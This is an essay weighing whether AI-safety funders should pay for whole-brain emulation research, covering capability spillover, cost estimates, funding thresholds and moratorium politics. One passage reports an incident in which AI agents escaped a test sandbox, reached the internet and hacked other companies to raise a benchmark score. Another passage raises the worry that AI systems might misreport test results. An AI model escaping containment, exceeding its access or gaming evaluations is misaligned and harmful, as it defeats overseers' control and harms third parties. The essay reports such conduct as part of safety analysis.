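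Tsvibt finds it implausible that a team could keep its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation, because the work would take many years and a large staff. Employees change jobs, and merely knowing that something is possible helps rivals reproduce it. The stages that Schons recommends would make secrecy harder. A team that had emulated a mouse would still be years away from emulating a human, and in that time someone else could enlarge the model of the mouse's cortex many times over and train it as an AI system.

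Researchers could in principle avoid the problem by copying a brain without understanding it, if a scanner could record every atom and a computer could simulate them all. But every practical proposal simplifies neurons and synapses, which requires knowing which details matter. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, agrees that emulation without understanding is impractical. He points out that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating individual transistors. And as tsvibt notes, a team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, which might be all an AI developer wanted.

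A team could also build an emulation without the slow processes by which neurons learn, so that AI developers could not copy them. Tsvibt thinks this emulation, which could not learn, would be about as useful as existing language models.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Researchers who cannot measure some mechanism in the brain might use an artificial network in its place and train the network until the whole model behaved correctly. This would make emulation easier but weaken the case for trusting the result.

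People expect an emulation to have human values because its parts work like those of a human brain. But training could produce the right behaviour through many different mechanisms, most of them not the human one. Like the worm connectome that walked like a fly, a human emulation with trained learning rules might pass every short test and then become less human as it gained experience.

Training a model to be useful is also easier than training it to be human. A team under pressure to show progress could therefore end up with a capable system that combines emulated parts of a human brain with parts that are nothing like one. According to tsvibt, the team would then have developed a method for turning partial emulations into more powerful AI, and shown AI companies that it works.

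### Would AI companies need the help?

One reader of the essay replied that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from emulation research, so a leak would hardly matter. Tsvibt answered that this undermines the reason for building emulations. An emulated person could protect humanity from AI only by doing something important that AI cannot yet do. The team that built the emulation would have been the first to put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it.

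This answer holds if a useful emulation is what tsvibt pictures, a person who becomes far more intelligent and outmanoeuvres AI. It is weaker if the emulation is meant to be a trustworthy supervisor. A supervisor could be valuable for their motives even if AI systems were already better at every task, and AI companies would then gain little by copying a mind less capable than their own products.

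The same reader thought emulation would be the safest technology to fund if governments banned AGI research. But Tsvibt thinks emulation research would make such a ban harder to maintain, because the ban would have to stop people from discovering better algorithms while emulation researchers looked for the brain's algorithms with official approval.

Another objection in that exchange was that data may not lead to understanding. Engineers can record every signal inside a language model and still struggle to explain how it works, so a complete recording of a brain might be just as hard to explain. But AI developers often improve systems they don't understand, and the enlarged mouse cortex that tsvibt imagines would need training rather than a theory of intelligence. Nobody has tested whether that would work. Tsvibt also says they are not a neuroscience expert, formed many of these opinions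 recently, and have not looked hard for a plan that avoids the problem.

### Companies looking for the brain's algorithms

The essay cites Flourish as evidence that AI developers would use discoveries about the brain, and says the company has $500 million to find the brain's core algorithm. News reports support this. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) repeats a Wired report that the company raised that amount in June at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth coming from Bezos. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described the funding talks in April, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Chowdhry's *Flourish* describes the company's aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm" and using it to build far more efficient AI.

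Flourish wants to cut AI's energy use by more than a factor of ten and to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. It does not plan to emulate anyone's brain, but its methods overlap with those of emulation research. According to SiliconANGLE, it will set up a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers believe play a key role in processing information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

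The Astera Institute, a research organisation led by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has even more money for similar work. Astera's *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) promises more than $600 million over ten years to study how the brain produces thought and intelligent behaviour. McCaleb's *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) announces over $1 billion for AGI research, also over ten years, though the two sums may overlap. The neuroscientists and AI researchers will work closely together. McCaleb hopes that brain-like AI will be easier to align with human values. He also says Astera will share its work openly, so anyone will be able to use the results even if he is wrong about alignment.

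American intelligence officials began funding the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex because they hoped it would improve machine learning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (2016). Most AI progress since then has come from language models, which owe little to that project. Ideas now seem to flow mainly from AI to brain research. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leading figures in connectomics, argue that AI will drive much of the future progress in mapping and modelling the brain.

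Flourish and Astera are good evidence that AI developers want knowledge about the brain, but weaker evidence that a safety grant would do much damage. If Flourish spends its money over five years, the two organisations will together spend about $200 million a year looking for the brain's algorithms, compared with the low tens of millions that Binder estimates for emulation. They might well find any useful algorithms without help from emulation researchers. Tsvibt replies that an unusually insightful emulation team could still find something the others had missed. But tsvibt concedes that if one of these organisations had already discovered the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project would have few secrets left to leak and might be worth racing to finish.

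### Byrnes's case for mapping the deep brain

Byrnes broadly agrees with tsvibt about projects to emulate a whole person. If someone announced such a project without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful. However, he has argued since 2023 that connectomics could make AGI safer, because researchers could learn different kinds of things from different parts of the brain.

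In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and several other large regions run general learning algorithms, which account for most of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that make pain unpleasant and food attractive, as well as the social instincts from which compassion, friendship and morality develop. He compares the first group to an AI system's learning method and the second to its reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training.

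He wants researchers to understand the drives before they understand the learning algorithms. If they understood the algorithms first, engineers could build a brain-like AGI without knowing how to make it care about people. Most neuroscientists interested in AI study the learning regions, and AI companies have strong reasons to pay for that work. Building a brain-like AGI requires solving the learning problem, but it doesn't require working out where compassion comes from.

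Wiring diagrams should help much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. In the cortex, a connectome mostly records what one animal has learned. Byrnes likens it to the parameters of a trained AI model, which reveal little about the method that produced them. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades, so another map of it would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem are more like a collection of separate devices, in which a few thousand groups of neurons do particular jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate they would need centuries to cover them all, and they tend to choose groups connected with common diseases, such as the ones that control hunger.

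Byrnes expects a connectome to help researchers decide which groups of cells to study in detail, though they could not identify the cells responsible for compassion from the connectome alone. He also worries that human social drives may differ from those of other animals, even chimpanzees. If they do, researchers could answer only some of his questions with a mouse connectome. He does not expect a basic human connectome before about 2040.

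IFP, a think tank in Washington, similarly tells policymakers that existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that knowing how those structures work could help engineers design better reward functions. This argument does not require future AI to be brain-like, since companies already use rewards to train language models. But a circuit that makes a mammal sociable may not translate into a useful reward for a system with no body, hormones or childhood.

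Tsvibt is somewhat open to connectomics but doubts that a funder could get the benefits Byrnes describes without the harm. A project aimed at emulating a person would have to map the cortex too. Tsvibt also distrusts proposals to accept slightly faster AI in exchange for better safety research, saying that people have made them before and that grantmakers have funded work that turned out to be much more harmful than they expected. Tsvibt compares such proposals to cars on a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which car it is. Byrnes thinks this goes too far. He would also want a large benefit to safety in return for any acceleration, but he would judge each proposal on its merits.

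Tsvibt and Byrnes have different goals. Tsvibt mainly wants to delay AGI and doubts that anyone will solve alignment soon. For Tsvibt, speeding up AGI even slightly would therefore do more harm than the research is likely to do good. Byrnes doesn't think AGI can be delayed indefinitely, so he wants to start slow but useful research now.

Both positions are much weaker if language models lead to AGI. In 2023 Byrnes expected these models to stall, and said that if they did not, AGI would come too soon for any other line of research to matter. They have not stalled so far. If companies reach AGI by 2030 with something close to current methods, there will probably be too little time for a map of the hypothalamus to help or for discoveries about the cortex to do much harm.

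### Binder's estimate

Binder tried to put a number on the acceleration. He asked how much of AI's progress comes from neuroscience, and what share of the relevant neuroscience a $100 million grant would represent. Multiplying the two gives the grant's contribution:

3% × 7% = 0.21%

0.21% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 3 percent is a judgement based on the history of deep learning and a comparison of research budgets. Binder lists 20 major advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience directly caused only two, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and the convolutional networks that computers used to recognise images from 1989. Another five have a weaker connection to neuroscience, and the remaining 13, including the transformer design behind language models, have none. He puts neuroscience's contribution at about 20 percent over the whole history, 5 percent over the past 15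 years and close to nothing over the past five. The world spends $2 billion to $4 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation and $100 billion to $200 billion on AI research. Binder argues that if neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, about 2 percent, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. He settles on an average of 3 percent, though he thinks the most likely figure is zero.

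The 7 percent comes from dividing $100 million by $1 billion to $2 billion, which is one of the conflicting totals Binder gives for annual spending on relevant neuroscience. Using his highest total would reduce the result to between 0.3 and 0.5 days, and using his lowest would raise it to about two days.

Binder's reasoning implies that a single $100 million grant would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days in total, whenever AGI arrives. Over ten years, neuroscience would contribute ten times as much to AI as it would in one year, but the grant would be only a tenth as large a share of the spending, so the two effects cancel. His table labels the result as an acceleration "per year of AI timeline", which wrongly suggests that a grant made ten years before AGI would bring it forward by eight days. The label would be correct for a donor who gave $100 million every year.

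Binder also considers the possibility that current AI methods will reach a limit and that the missing idea will come from the brain. He supposes a 20 percent chance of such a discovery in any decade and that it would bring AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10 percent. He calls this generous and leaves it out of his central estimate, but using it in place of the 3 percent gives about 2.6 days.

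| Case | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Grant's share of neuroscience | AGI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 7% | 2.6 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

### What the average leaves out

The 2.6 days is an average. Over a decade, $100 million is about 0.7 percent of the relevant spending, so the grant gets credit for 0.7 percent of the 20 percent chance that a breakthrough brings AGI forward by five years. The grant therefore has about one chance in 700 of bringing AGI forward by that much, and otherwise it has no effect on timing. A funder could ignore losing a few days of safety work, but losing five years might mean that researchers never finished it. If the damage grows faster than the time lost, the average understates the expected damage.

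The calculation also assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally likely to produce a discovery that helps AI. Tsvibt expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few dangerous partial emulations soon, because most of it has other goals. But an emulation project would have to look for the brain's learning rules. If each dollar spent on it were ten times as likely to produce something useful to AI developers, the 2.6 days would become 26. Tsvibt also doesn't find the historical record reassuring. Neuroscience may have contributed little to AI because neuroscientists don't yet understand much of the brain, and a successful emulation project would change that.

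The average also combines very different futures. While AI companies are making rapid progress on their own, discoveries about the brain may add almost nothing. But during a moratorium on ordinary AI research, the same discoveries could account for much of the remaining progress. Binder thinks emulations would be worth having mainly if there is a moratorium, so the spillover could be largest in the one future where his grant has much value.

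Binder calls the acceleration "essentially negligible", and it is when compared with a forecast of five to ten years. But the benefit he expects from the grant is also tiny. At 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, $100 million would remove 0.03 basis points of existential risk, and he subtracts nothing for spillover. His central estimate of 0.8 days of acceleration would cancel that benefit if getting AGI a year earlier raised the risk by more than about 14 basis points, or 0.14 percentage points. In the breakthrough case, about 4 basis points would be enough. Many people who work on AI safety would say that losing a year raises the risk by much more than either figure, so on Binder's own numbers they would have reason to think the grant harmful as well as poor value.

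Whether brain research would speed up dangerous AI depends on which research is funded. Faster microscopes or better proofreading software would give AI developers little they could use directly, but a working account of how neurons learn might help them a great deal. Government agencies and Google already pay for better scanning, so a safety grant would add most by funding work on how neurons learn, which is also the riskier research.

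## Whether an emulation would reduce risk, and what a grant would buy

A grant that might slightly speed up AI could still be worth making if a finished emulation made AI much safer. Binder, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that it would. No large safety funder appears to have published its own assessment of how useful an emulation would be.

### What an emulation would cost to run

Binder estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or newer chips with the same total capacity. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $350 million, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

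Memory determines the number of chips. The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to store each one's strength, the neurons it connects and the effects of its recent activity. A simple program would also recalculate every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take 400,000 to a million chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so nearly all of those calculations would change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal arrived, working out in one step how it had changed since the last update. Binder thinks that with this method and less precise arithmetic, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations.

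The stored information would still fill about 2 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80:

2,000,000 ÷ 80 = 25,000 chips

Binder rounds this down to 20,000 chips. His figure assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the emulation behaves, which nobody has shown for a detailed brain model. If they have to keep every synapse, the emulation needs about 40,000 chips and costs $80,000 an hour. Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed, though each would probably cost more to rent.

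The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step and exchange signals with the others before the next begins. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes about 11. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. A larger and more expensive set of chips could calculate faster, but at 100 times human speed each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

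An hour of an emulated person's thinking would therefore cost $40,000 at normal human speed, or $8,000 at five times that speed. Binder puts the cost of a senior office worker at $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive. It compares even less favorably with AI, because the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips each.

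Engineers might need less computing if they trained a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than Binder's figure for an emulation, which suggests that a large reduction is possible. Binder thinks a small network could probably learn to imitate a person's next few seconds of behaviour. Imitating how their beliefs and memories change over years would be harder, because engineers might have to run the emulation for years to produce enough examples, and those would be years of a person's experience. The smaller network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, which would remove much of the reason to trust it.

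AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing and could justify the high price of a few emulated supervisors if those supervisors offered something that neither living people nor AI systems could. Binder considers it easier to build an AI system with predictable limits than to rely on the limits of a human mind. He also thinks emulations would add little to public confidence in an oversight board that could hire living people. That leaves three uses that depend on an emulation being a particular person or having human values.

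### Copies of trusted people

Salamon and Shulman hoped that copies of people would be easier to test and control than the originals. Salamon described testing a copy repeatedly from the same saved state, then giving it a carefully limited job. Its operators could save it when it was most productive and return it to that state when it tired. Copies of one person might also coordinate better than a group of strangers. Emulations might find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with, because they would speed up as computers did.

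Binder's estimates weaken several of these advantages. Delays between chips limit how much an emulation can speed up, however fast the chips become. Some later supporters expected digital people to be cheaper to consult than living ones, so that a human could check more of an AI system's decisions, but by Binder's figures they would cost at least 40 times as much. Resetting remains an advantage over living people, since nobody can return a living official to the same starting point and rerun a decision, but not over AI systems, which developers can already copy, reset and retest.

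Binder also questions whether the copies would be trustworthy. Scanning with current methods would kill the volunteer, and a slightly wrong functional model might leave the emulation "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances that no human has faced, and someone honest in ordinary life might not stay honest there. Developers would have put far more effort into designing and testing AI systems than emulations, and Binder thinks they can see much more of what happens inside an AI system.

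Supporters can answer by pointing to recent failures of AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If developers still have such problems when AGI arrives, a copied person with ordinary human faults might be a safer supervisor.

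But on Binder's schedule, AI would do most of the work of building the emulation. People who didn't trust AI systems would have to rely on them to model the neurons correctly and to report honestly whether the tests had succeeded. They could check some of this, for example by comparing an emulated mouse with a living one, but a subtle change in an emulated person's loyalties would be much harder to notice.

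Salamon recognised that people could abuse this kind of control. A government could use resets to keep someone's goals the way it wanted, and a group of copies could use large amounts of hardware to take power. She also thought moral objections might stop people from confining copies to such tightly controlled roles.

### A starting point for superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to start with a faithful emulation and gradually make it more intelligent, in the hope that a mind with human values would keep them as it became more capable. Salamon suggested trying small variations, as evolution does, and copying any that worked.

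Changing an emulated mind without changing its values would be difficult. Salamon compared the brain to badly organised software and warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Binder similarly argues that small changes in brain chemistry already affect personality, and that making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger change. He expects its effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI system whose structure engineers chose. Researchers could reset an emulation that went wrong, but only after noticing the problem. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, they would need two years to see how a modified person developed over ten.

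Competition is another obstacle. Ordinary AI would probably be more capable than the emulation from the start and easier to improve, so any company that kept developing ordinary AI would pull ahead. Binder concludes that the plan could succeed only if everyone stopped improving ordinary AI while the emulation caught up, which he thinks would require a global moratorium.

### A specimen of human values

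Researchers might also study an emulation as a working example of human values. They could pause it during a moral decision, see which neurons were active, change one of them and run the decision again. This might help them design AI that cares about people. A few emulations might be enough, so the running cost would matter less than for a large workforce of emulations.

Apart from timing, one problem is that people's values differ, so a single brain could be misleading, and each additional brain would require another volunteer to die. Researchers would particularly like to know what people would value after thinking for a very long time. But an emulation's answer would depend on the learning rules that are hardest to model, and no living person could provide a comparison. Binder thinks there are cheaper sources of information. Researchers can interview and run experiments with living people,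 and language models have already learned a great deal about morality from human writing.

Those sources mostly show what people value, not how the brain makes them act on it. A language model can describe kindness accurately without being motivated by it, whereas an emulation might show where the motivation comes from. Binder replies that neuroscientists will probably learn useful things about the brain's reward circuits long before anyone completes an emulation. That supports funding research like the deep-brain mapping Byrnes recommends, but weakens the case for going on to emulate a whole person.

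### The calculation for $100 million

Binder gives emulations little chance of reducing risk if AI companies continue to compete freely. His calculation therefore considers only a scenario in which governments recognise the danger and impose a moratorium. That scenario starts when AI can already do most of the research, so building an emulation takes 12 months. He estimates that a $100 million grant made before AGI would shorten this by 0.3 months, or nine days, based on how much of the early work would still be useful.

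A grant that speeds up the emulation by nine days helps only if the moratorium collapses during those nine days. The grant makes no difference if the moratorium lasts for decades, because the emulation will be ready in time anyway, or if it collapses after a month, because the emulation will be too late even with the grant.

To estimate how likely the grant is to make a difference, Binder supposes that the moratorium has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month. With T as the number of months needed to build an emulation and d as the number of months saved, the gain is approximately:

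h × d × e<sup>−hT</sup>

The last term is the chance that the moratorium survives for T months, and h × d is the chance that it collapses during the time the grant saves. Raising h makes a collapse in those nine days more likely, but it also makes the moratorium less likely to last that long. The two effects balance when h is 1/T, which means that the average moratorium lasts exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. With T at 12 and d at 0.3, the gain is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent. The same formula gives these results for other moratoriums:

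| Average length of moratorium | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Binder uses 0.3 percent because a real moratorium is unlikely to have the most favourable length. This looks somewhat low, since any average length between about four months and seven years gives at least 0.3 percent. But Binder also says that emulation could take several years after AGI. If it took three years and the grant still saved only nine days, even a moratorium of the most favourable length would give only about 0.3 percent.

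He then multiplies by three more numbers. He gives a 10 percent chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. If they would, he gives a 10 percent chance that international politics would allow a moratorium. Finally, he assumes that having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points, which he calls generous:

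0.3% × 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

A reduction of 0.03 basis points is three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe. Dividing by the cost, a tenth of a billion dollars, gives 0.3 basis points per billion. Binder does the same for a smaller and a larger grant:

| Grant | Months saved | Basis points removed | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
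| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first $10 million provides half the benefit of the full $100 million, so the remaining $90 million scores only about 0.17. This difference depends on Binder's unexplained assumption about how much time the first few million dollars would save.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Binder calls his framework "deliberately very stylized", and most of its inputs are judgements that nobody can check. The next table illustrates how the score for $100 million changes with different inputs. Only the first row is Binder's estimate.

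| Inputs | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Binder's own | 0.3 |
| Moratorium of the most favourable length | 0.9 |
| Grant saves 3 months | About 3 |
| 50% that emulations are useful, 30% that a moratorium is possible | 4.5 |
| 50%, 30% and 3 months saved | About 45 |
| 3% that emulations are useful, 3% that a moratorium is possible | 0.03 |

Saving three months is close to the most that Binder's method allows. People can disagree more about the two probabilities. Someone who expects AI systems to remain untrustworthy could reasonably put the chance that emulations are useful at 50 percent. That person might also expect more visible accidents and therefore a better chance of a moratorium. Because the two estimates would tend to rise together, supporters and sceptics could easily reach scores a hundred times apart.

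The calculation also leaves out the chance that emulation arrives before AGI, which is at least 5 percent on a cautious AGI forecast. If a $100 million grant raised that chance from 5 percent to 5.03 percent, Binder's figures of 10 percent for usefulness and 1,000 basis points for the benefit imply that it would remove another 0.03 basis points of risk, doubling the grant's score. Nobody knows whether a grant of that size would have this effect, but the increase needed is so small that leaving it out could matter.

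None of these scores subtracts anything for the harm the research might do by speeding up dangerous AI.

### Comparison with published funding bars

A funder needs a minimum score to decide whether 0.3 is good enough. The large safety funders don't appear to publish one. In the 2025 forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a commenter who appears to work at Longview Philanthropy wrote that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors on AI safety, but did not give a minimum. Binder mentions a minimum without stating it, but thinks $10 million for emulation could be above it and $1 billion would be well below.

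Other writers have suggested funding bars, usually as a price for removing one basis point of risk. *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new grantmaker, suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, or 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Its author later called these figures "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust".

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) gives three thresholds for the cost of reducing existential risk, derived several years before publication. The first is the money available to reduce existential risk divided by the total risk, or about $5.4 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points). A funder should be eager to support any project that costs less. The second is the cost of technical AI safety research, between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, based on guesses about how much the whole field has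 reduced risk. The third, $3 billion per basis point, comes from imagining a project that employs tens of millions of people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. NunoSempere would definitely reject anything more expensive.

| Project or bar | Cost of one basis point | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 0.8 to 560 |
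| Proposed new fund | $100 million to $1 billion | 1 to 10 |
| $10 million for emulation | $670 million | 1.5 |
| Definitely reject | Above $3 billion | Below 0.33 |
| $100 million for emulation | $3.3 billion | 0.3 |
| $1 billion for emulation | $20 billion | 0.05 |

On Binder's inputs, the $100 million grant falls just below the level for definite rejection. That level is uncertain, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion, so the small difference means little. The gap between emulation and ordinary safety research is more informative. NunoSempere's median estimate for this research is about $27 million per basis point, or 37 basis points per billion dollars, which is more than 100 times Binder's score for the grant. Changing only the two probabilities to 50 and 30 percent would bring emulation into the proposed fund's range but leave it far below that median.

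NunoSempere reports that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world. That implies a much more lenient bar of $20 billion per basis point, which even the $1 billion emulation grant would just meet. But NunoSempere thinks the figure was meant for comparing existential risk with global health. A funder that has already decided to work on existential risk should compare emulation with the other ways of reducing that risk.

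Funders should lower their bar for grants as they get richer, because they run out of their best opportunities. NunoSempere assumed that $3 billion to $15 billion was available in total. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. A $100 million emulation grant would take up to a tenth of that. The grant would be easier to justify if safety researchers ran short of good projects, but not merely because Coefficient Giving could afford it.

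### Whether a moratorium has become more likely

Calls to slow AI have become much more common since mid-2026, which might be a reason to raise Binder's 10 percent. In June, Anthropic suggested a global agreement to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the request as preparation for future coordination. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked the other companies, OpenAI's chief executive,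 Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and made more detailed proposals in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. But he opposes a general pause. By December he was saying that the United States should pause only if China did too, and that the chances of this were "very low" but worth pursuing (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026).

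Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, goes further and recently called for a moratorium on developing new models, according to Daily Baltic's *Great-power rivalry makes an AI pause nearly impossible, Tammet says* (2026). A moratorium would create something like the conditions in which Binder thinks emulation could help, but there is no evidence that Tallinn wants one for that reason.

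Most of these proposals would not provide the moratorium in Binder's calculation, which would have to bind all the leading developers, including those in China, for around a year while still allowing AI to work on neuroscience. A wait of 60 to 90 days is much too short. Several such waits might add up to a year, but companies would release stronger AI between them, so the danger would keep growing while researchers built the emulation.

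Outside observers mostly doubt that governments will agree to anything stricter. Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, told Estonian broadcaster ERR that rivalry between the great powers makes a moratorium unlikely, though he thought AI companies might slow down voluntarily. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also points to competing incentives. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was slightly more hopeful before the two leaders met, and advised readers not to rule out an agreement.

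A crisis could quickly weaken political resistance to a moratorium. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only when a crisis makes the dangers of doing nothing obvious. OpenAI's pause after its security breach is a small example of such a reaction. Binder's moratorium would begin near AGI, when serious accidents may be more likely, so today's resistance is an imperfect guide to what the moratorium would face then.

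Doubling the estimated chance of a moratorium to 20 percent would be reasonable given this evidence, but would raise the score for $100 million only to 0.6. Even if a moratorium were certain, the score would be 3 with Binder's other inputs unchanged. Stronger political support might also make a moratorium last longer. If the average length rose from one year to ten, finishing the emulation nine days sooner would be only a quarter as valuable.

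A funder who expected a moratorium could instead pay to make it more stable. If the moratorium would last a year on average, its chance of collapsing is 8.3 percent each month. In Binder's model, cutting that to 8.1 percent would improve the odds of having an emulation in time by about as much as the $100 million grant. Better ways to check that countries are complying might achieve this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has already held a funding round for controls built into AI chips, which could help enforce a moratorium whether or not anyone is building an emulation.

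## The case that emulation is a neglected bet

Nearly all the value in Binder's estimate comes from one unlikely future, in which governments impose a moratorium when AGI is close. Supporters of emulation want funders to also prepare for futures in which AGI comes decades later than most forecasts, or governments stop it long before it is close. Safety funders have already spent heavily on the possibility that AGI comes soon, so supporters argue that some new funding should go to work that would be useful if it doesn't.

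### A hedge against late or halted AGI

Koene's case for emulation as insurance is one version of this argument, but the comparison can mislead. A homeowner accepts a small average loss to avoid being ruined by a fire, whereas a safety funder is trying to prevent a single catastrophe and should choose whatever reduces that risk the most on average. Hedging makes sense for this funder only because each approach has a limited number of good projects. After hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, the best remaining project that assumes early AGI may be fairly weak, while the best emulation project may still be unfunded.

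Suppose a funder sees an 80 percent chance of AGI within 15 years and a 20 percent chance of a long delay or halt, and thinks emulation would help only if there is a delay or halt. Emulation research would then have to score five times as high in that case as the funder's next-best grant does overall. If that grant matches NunoSempere's median for technical safety research, 37 basis points per billion dollars, emulation would need to score 185. If the best safety projects already have funding and the next one scores only 5, emulation would need 25. On Binder's other inputs, a $100 million grant scores 3 even if a moratorium is certain, but that assumes the grant saves only nine days after AGI. He didn't estimate what it could achieve if AGI were 40 years away and emulation had time to come first.

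The delay also has to last more than 20 years on Schons's optimistic dates. People would have to notice early that efforts to align ordinary AI were failing, and then hold AI back, because a half-finished emulation would be no help if a company built a dangerous AGI in 2030.

Funding emulation now must also achieve something that funding it later could not. If AI progress stalled in 2032, funders could start an emulation programme then, with better microscopes and more reason to think they needed it. Supporters can reply that the research has to proceed in stages and new laboratories take years to staff, so an established field would be well ahead of one starting from nothing.

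The hedging argument depends on rejecting Binder's assumption that AGI will arrive within 20 years, so a funder who shared his confidence would give it little weight. It also doesn't address tsvibt's objection about danger, and the spillover could be largest in the futures the hedge is meant for.

### Enhancing living people instead

A funder could accept the hedging argument and still prefer a different hedge. Tsvibt, who also takes late AGI seriously, would rather make people more intelligent. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares emulation with gene editing, brain implants, transplanted neurons and better tools for thinking. The goal is to create many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average, a level that would occur by chance in about one in a trillion births. Tsvibt thinks nobody alive can work out how to build AGI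 safely, but that people this capable might.

Besides the danger of partial success, tsvibt objects that fully testing an emulation would be extremely expensive, and that researchers testing one part of it might not know what to compare it with. Enhancement avoids much of this, and is less likely to distort human values, because it starts with a working human brain.

Tsvibt's preferred method is to make a child from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Existing genetic scores explain about 12 percent of the differences in IQ between people, which tsvibt rounds down to a ninth. Selecting for a high score raises IQ by the strength of the selection multiplied by the square root of that share:

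10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points

Choosing among a few embryos cannot provide ten standard deviations of selection. Tsvibt thinks repeated selection among laboratory-grown cells could do so in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if researchers learn to make those cells divide the way cells do when they form sperm and eggs. Even then, a gain of 3.3 standard deviations would take the child of average parents less than halfway to seven standard deviations above average. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the selected genetic variants keep adding up in a genome with far more of them than anyone has ever had.

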